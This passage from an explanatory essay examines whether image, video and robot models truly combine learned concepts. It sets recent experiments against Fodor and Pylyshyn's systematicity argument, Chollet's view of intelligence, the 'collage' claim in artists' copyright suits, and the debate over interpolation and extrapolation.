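Other robot studies are more encouraging. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) found that robot models could combine factors such as object types and table textures, although on a real robot they needed data from earlier robots to do so. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) improved three models' performance on new combinations of skills by also training them on instructions that nobody had demonstrated in that scene. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports "the first signs of compositional generalization", including a robot that folded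 laundry without any laundry data from that robot. But this is a company's account of its own product rather than a controlled test with held-out pairs.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

How a system receives its input matters in all these cases, but explicit labels don't always help. Li, Wang and colleagues gave their video models the pendulum's length as a number. When they changed the number but not the picture, the length calculated from the pendulum's motion in Wan's videos changed by a median of only 0.31%. The number and the picture had always agreed in training, so the model could ignore one of them. By contrast, when Sethi and colleagues specified a size as a number, their image models had no other source for it.

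Recombination is also not always easier than extrapolation. The recurrent networks did better on longer sequences than on new commands with "jump", though the longer sequences also contained new combinations. In *ViDecide* (2026), video models had to solve puzzles larger than any in their training data. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none, while models that generated them one at a time solved 32–51%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model's design as well as the task.

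Video and robotics models also have to predict how objects affect one another over time, whereas an image generator can place two objects side by side without predicting what happens when they collide. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that models of a robot's surroundings could often predict free movement in new combinations of situation and action, but did much worse when objects touched. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) likewise found that, outside their training conditions, video models had the most trouble with deforming objects, particles and complicated controls.

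Errors can also build up over time. The pendulum models generated two seconds at a time and used the result as the start of the next two. When the researchers replaced these starting frames with correct ones, the error in horizontal position fell by 61–76%. A video may therefore go wrong because of a small early mistake, even if the model can continue the motion correctly from the right starting point.

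## Is this genuine learning or the rearrangement of stored pieces?

The answer depends partly on what "genuine learning" means. People use the phrase for at least five different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The output is new | The picture matches no training image, either as a whole or in its parts |
| Success is systematic | A model that can draw some combinations of a given form can draw the others too |
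| Success is productive | The model can draw larger combinations than any in its training data |
| The model represents concepts separately and uses them | Changing the internal activity for one concept changes that concept in the picture and nothing else |
| The model has learned a general rule | Accuracy holds up for values outside the training range |

Of these five claims, novelty is the easiest to establish. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that two networks trained on separate sets of faces drew nearly the same new face, which neither could have copied. But an image of random noise would also be new, so most of the disagreement is about the other four claims.

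Systematic success alone doesn't prove learning either. A drawing program with separate settings for shape and colour can produce every combination of the two, but only because a programmer wrote it that way.

### The argument from systematicity

The best-known sceptical argument comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are the wrong kind of system to explain thought. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had only memorised a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that people build both thoughts from the same parts.

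They made the same argument about perception. They wrote that it would be very strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, the unit that stands for a whole thought has no internal structure. Nothing connects the unit for "John loves the girl" with the unit for "the girl loves John", so a network could have either one alone. A designer could make sure it had both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this only stipulates the result. They wanted a mechanism that guarantees it, because without one a network can be systematic only by accident.

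Image generators have gaps in their systematic behaviour. Fu and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 was much worse at drawing "a rabbit chasing a tiger" than "a tiger chasing a rabbit". Stable Diffusion 2.1 rarely drew scenes missing from its training captions. Zhang and colleagues showed with circles and triangles that success can depend on the initial weights even in small models. In these cases, systematic behaviour depends on the data and the training run.

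But the small models also provide good evidence against the argument. When Sethi and colleagues trained models on 75% of the combinations of shape and colour, the models drew all the others correctly. Colour and position were easier to combine. Trained on only 25% of these combinations, and given no rule for combining the two, the models got the colour right in 97% of held-out combinations and the position right in more than 99%.

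The gaps tend to appear where one arrangement is much more familiar than another, or where the training data leaves the meaning of a label unclear. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected them to be arbitrary. Varied training data can therefore make a network systematic, at least for simple properties, but does not guarantee this.

Bradley's local design, in which each part of the picture depends only on its surroundings, comes closer to the mechanism they asked for. It enforces a kind of systematic behaviour without using symbols. But Bradley had to build in this restriction, which suits objects that have little to do with one another. It would not obviously help with "chasing", which connects distant parts of a scene.

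### Larger combinations

Fodor and Pylyshyn also discussed productivity, the ability to form an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited number of parts. They relied on it less, because their opponents could deny that people's ability is unlimited. For example, hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it is grammatical.

They answered that such failures come from limited memory and attention, not from limited knowledge of the language. They pointed out that people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper.

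Bradley's study also provides the clearest evidence of productivity in image generators. One model trained on scenes with up to three objects could draw seven. Another, conditioned on colours instead of positions, was trained on up to five objects and could handle seven colours. These are modest extensions, and other models in the study failed to go beyond their training data.

The pencil-and-paper test has a rough equivalent for generators. Mun and colleagues more than doubled FLUX.2-Klein-9B's score on GenEval 2 by having it redraw and edit its pictures. But a separate system found the mistakes, whereas a person with a pencil usually finds their own. The result suggests that some of the generator's failures are failures of performance, but it doesn't show that the generator itself represents what the finished scene should contain.

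### Shared parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn added that a word must contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. "Brown" does so in "brown cow", but "bucket" doesn't in the idiom "kicked the bucket". A generator that draws a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one handles "strawberry" a little like an idiom, with the colour fixed as part of the whole.

Park and colleagues produced the best evidence that a generator can have shared parts. They changed the component for "blue" inside a small model and got images of small blue circles before ordinary prompts could produce them.

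Even small models separate some concepts better than others. Sethi and colleagues' four-skill model usually got the shape wrong when given a position outside the training range, but never the colour. Bradley found that SDXL separates concepts only partially.

If researchers found fully separate, reusable parts in a large generator, the two sides would agree about what the generator does and how, but they could still describe the discovery differently. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might implement a structured system, much as electronic circuits implement a computer program, so they could say that the generator had turned out to implement one. Their opponents could say that a network had learned structure without anyone building it in.

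### Skill bought with data

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) raises a different objection, which applies even to a generator with no gaps. Developers can achieve almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a system handles new situations. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge.

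A person who plays chess well must have learned how, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not, because its developers may have designed it only to play chess.

Claims based on commercial generators have a serious problem, because a better score on a public benchmark may reflect wider coverage in the training data rather than a better ability to combine concepts. These generators train on billions of pictures, and developers can add more pictures of whatever the generators draw badly.

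Controlled experiments largely avoid the problem, because the researchers know what data the model was trained on. In one run by Sethi and colleagues, a model trained on 32 combinations of eight shapes and sixteen colours drew the other 96 correctly, which memorising the training combinations can't explain. Redhardt and colleagues found that, at least in mathematical tasks, the fraction of combinations a model needs in training to generalise to the rest shrinks as the total number grows.

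By Chollet's standard, though, the model was inefficient, because it needed about 15,000 pictures, or 470 for each training combination, to learn flat coloured shapes. A comparison with people would have to account for their years of earlier visual experience, since these networks start with random weights.

Chollet also wants systems to cope with situations their creators did not plan for, and holds that skill at a single task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task involves learning many new skills. Drawing pictures does not meet that condition, so no score on it could demonstrate intelligence, however new the combinations were. Compositional generalisation is a more limited requirement, and a narrow generator can meet it without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is a good measure when the system is only meant to do that task.

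### Is a generator a collage tool?

In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over the use of artists' work to train image generators. A heading in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) calls Midjourney a "21st-century collage tool". The phrase suggests that a generator keeps copies of other people's pictures and cuts them up to make new ones.

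The judge, William Orrick, dismissed many of the claims that autumn but let the artists revise them. According to Akin Gump's *Amended Complaints Filed in Copyright Cases* (2023), the points they had to address included which images were involved and whether the generated pictures were "substantially similar" to them. In August 2024, Orrick let the artists proceed with their argument that the model itself is an infringing copy. That argument depends on whether their works exist inside the system in some form, according to the New York University law journal JIPEL. This is a separate question from whether the system can combine concepts, because a generator could do so and still contain copies of particular paintings.

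A generator can't contain a usable copy of every training image. The original Stable Diffusion has roughly 1 billion parameters and trained on about 2.3 billion images, so it has less than one parameter per image. But it did store some images, and researchers have extracted near-copies of about a hundred. It also kept drawing the same sofa under different pictures on the wall, which is collage in the ordinary sense.

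Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics seem to support the collage description more generally. Their formula, which keeps the whole training set and assembles pictures from pieces of it, predicts the output of small convolutional networks very well. They also note that the method resembles early texture-synthesis programs, which filled an area with a pattern by reusing patches of a sample. Few people would say these programs had learned what they were drawing.

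Whether a mosaic amounts to copying depends on how much each piece reveals about its source. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, and a blue edge that small could come from thousands of photographs. Every digital picture rearranges pixel colours that have appeared before, so calling an image a rearrangement tells us little unless the pieces are large enough to recognise. For simplified models, Hunt and colleagues' formula puts the boundary where a patch contains enough information to identify one training image.

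A supply of pieces also doesn't explain how a system combines them correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a similar gap in the work of the philosopher David Hume, who thought of ideas as rather like pictures. Hume explained the idea of a unicorn as a combination of a horse and a horn. But his main principle, association, only covers which ideas tend to occur together, so he had to add a separate faculty of imagination to recombine them.

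A stock of image patches doesn't explain why the prompt "a blue star" produces a blue star. The mosaic theory leaves out the prompt, so it can't show that successful combinations are only collages.

### Is it only interpolation?

Another common objection is that neural networks merely interpolate between their training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that neural networks almost never interpolate, under a standard definition of the term.

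The definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples xᵢ:

$$x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. A new example counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the training examples or on its boundary, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. This test differs from checking whether a single value, such as a radius, lies within its training range.

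With many dimensions, almost everything lies outside. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a theorem from 1988 states that, as d grows, a new point is almost certain to fall outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that generalising from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation.

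Balestriero and colleagues also ran real images from ImageNet through a trained recognition network that converts each one into 512 numbers, then kept only some of those numbers. When they kept 10, 90% of new pictures were inside the hull of about a million training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since such networks often classify new pictures correctly, the researchers concluded that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed.

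Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that this definition can miss real interpolation. If the data lies along a curved line, a new point halfway along the curve between two training points is between them in any useful sense, but it counts as extrapolation because it isn't on the straight line that joins them.

To look for such hidden curves, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classification accuracy, and in that smaller space most new pictures were inside the hull. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

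Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points look as if they lie inside a hull when they don't. The unchanged accuracy partly answers this, since it shows that the compression kept what the network needed for its task. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being close to a training example mattered more than being inside the hull. The networks were more often right about the closer pictures, and this was especially true of the better networks.

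Both papers tested networks that recognise pictures rather than draw them, but the definition can also be applied to held-out combinations in image generation. In Okawa's experiment, the eight kinds of shape are the corners of a cube, and the small blue triangle has the code 111. Examples can average 1 for all three digits only if every one of them is itself 111. The same reasoning applies to the other corners, so every held-out corner counts as extrapolation. Sethi and colleagues instead call a test on unseen pairs of familiar values "compositional interpolation", but the choice of name doesn't change how well the models did.

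"Mere interpolation" therefore explains little, but the worry behind it is reasonable. If models succeed only close to their training examples, users can't rely on them for unusual requests. Researchers can test how far models generalise by measuring how accuracy falls with distance from the training data. The results on reversed roles suggest that it can fall sharply even when every object is familiar.

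### Failure outside the training range

Poor extrapolation counts against the claim that a model has learned a general rule. A network that had learned to draw circles of any radius would not fail at a radius of 27 pixels after training on radii up to 20.

A model's failure to produce features outside its training range is weak evidence that it can't recombine familiar ones. It can learn that colour and shape vary separately without being able to produce a colour it has never seen. To draw a blue star, it needs only a familiar blue and a familiar star. Failures outside the range do count against recombination when they affect other concepts, as happened when an unfamiliar position made a model draw a familiar shape badly.

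Even when models fail, they do not always reproduce the nearest training example. Sethi and colleagues compared their models with a baseline that always draws the closest size from training, such as a radius of 20 when the request is 25. The models beat this baseline at every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, even at sizes where they failed the accuracy test. They had learned something about how the requested number relates to the size, though not an exact rule.

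Part of the difficulty comes from how the requested size is encoded. When a simple linear layer encoded it, the models correctly drew 51.5% of sizes outside the training range. With two other standard encodings, they drew only 7.1% and 9.9% correctly, although they could still draw every training size. A failure to extrapolate may therefore be due as much to the input format as to limits on what the image network can learn.

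### Comparison with people

If people also make mistakes with complicated scenes, it seems unfair to demand perfection from a generator. Fu and colleagues have some relevant evidence, though it concerns recognition rather than drawing. In each task, people or models had to work out a visual rule, such as "the shapes are the same", from labelled examples and apply it to a new picture. Each of the 23 rules involved two to six objects.

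People were more accurate than all five vision-language models in the test, but they also got worse as the number of objects grew. Each extra object reduced people's odds of a correct answer by about 12%, and the models' odds by 11–17%. With six objects, four of the five models did no better than guessing. The comparison is not exact, because people received feedback after every answer and could keep earlier examples in view. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old.

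People also do worse on crowded scenes, so handling them without any decline can't be a requirement for genuine learning. This makes it harder to treat every such decline as proof that a system can't combine concepts.

Systematicity requires that someone who can handle one arrangement can also handle its reverse, even if they make other mistakes. A person may draw a rabbit chasing a tiger badly, with the wrong number of legs or a tiger that looks like a dog, and still know which animal should be in front. A generator that keeps putting the tiger behind the rabbit is getting the roles wrong. The fact that people also make mistakes is a better excuse for an occasional wrong count in a crowded picture than for a consistent preference for the familiar roles.

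Fu and colleagues did not ask people to draw the reversed scenes, so their study can't show how large that difference is. A fairer comparison would give people and generators the same pairs of prompts and count swapped roles separately from poor drawing.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to tell whether a disagreement is only about words is to ask whether the two sides expect different results. Two people can expect a model to produce the same picture of a blue star even if one calls it "interpolation" and the other calls it "extrapolation". The same is true of people who disagree about whether a mosaic of tiny, untraceable patches is a "collage", or whether a skill that took thousands of examples to learn is "genuine".

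Other disagreements lead to different predictions. If large generators store particular artworks, researchers should be able to recover more of them. If generators use separate parts for "cat", "mouse" and "chaser", changing one part should swap the roles without changing the animals. If their failures come only from unbalanced training data, a generator trained on many relations in both directions should also be able to reverse a relation it has seen in only one direction. Malakouti and Kovashka's retraining of SDXL is only a small step towards that last test, because it mainly weakened the familiar scenes.
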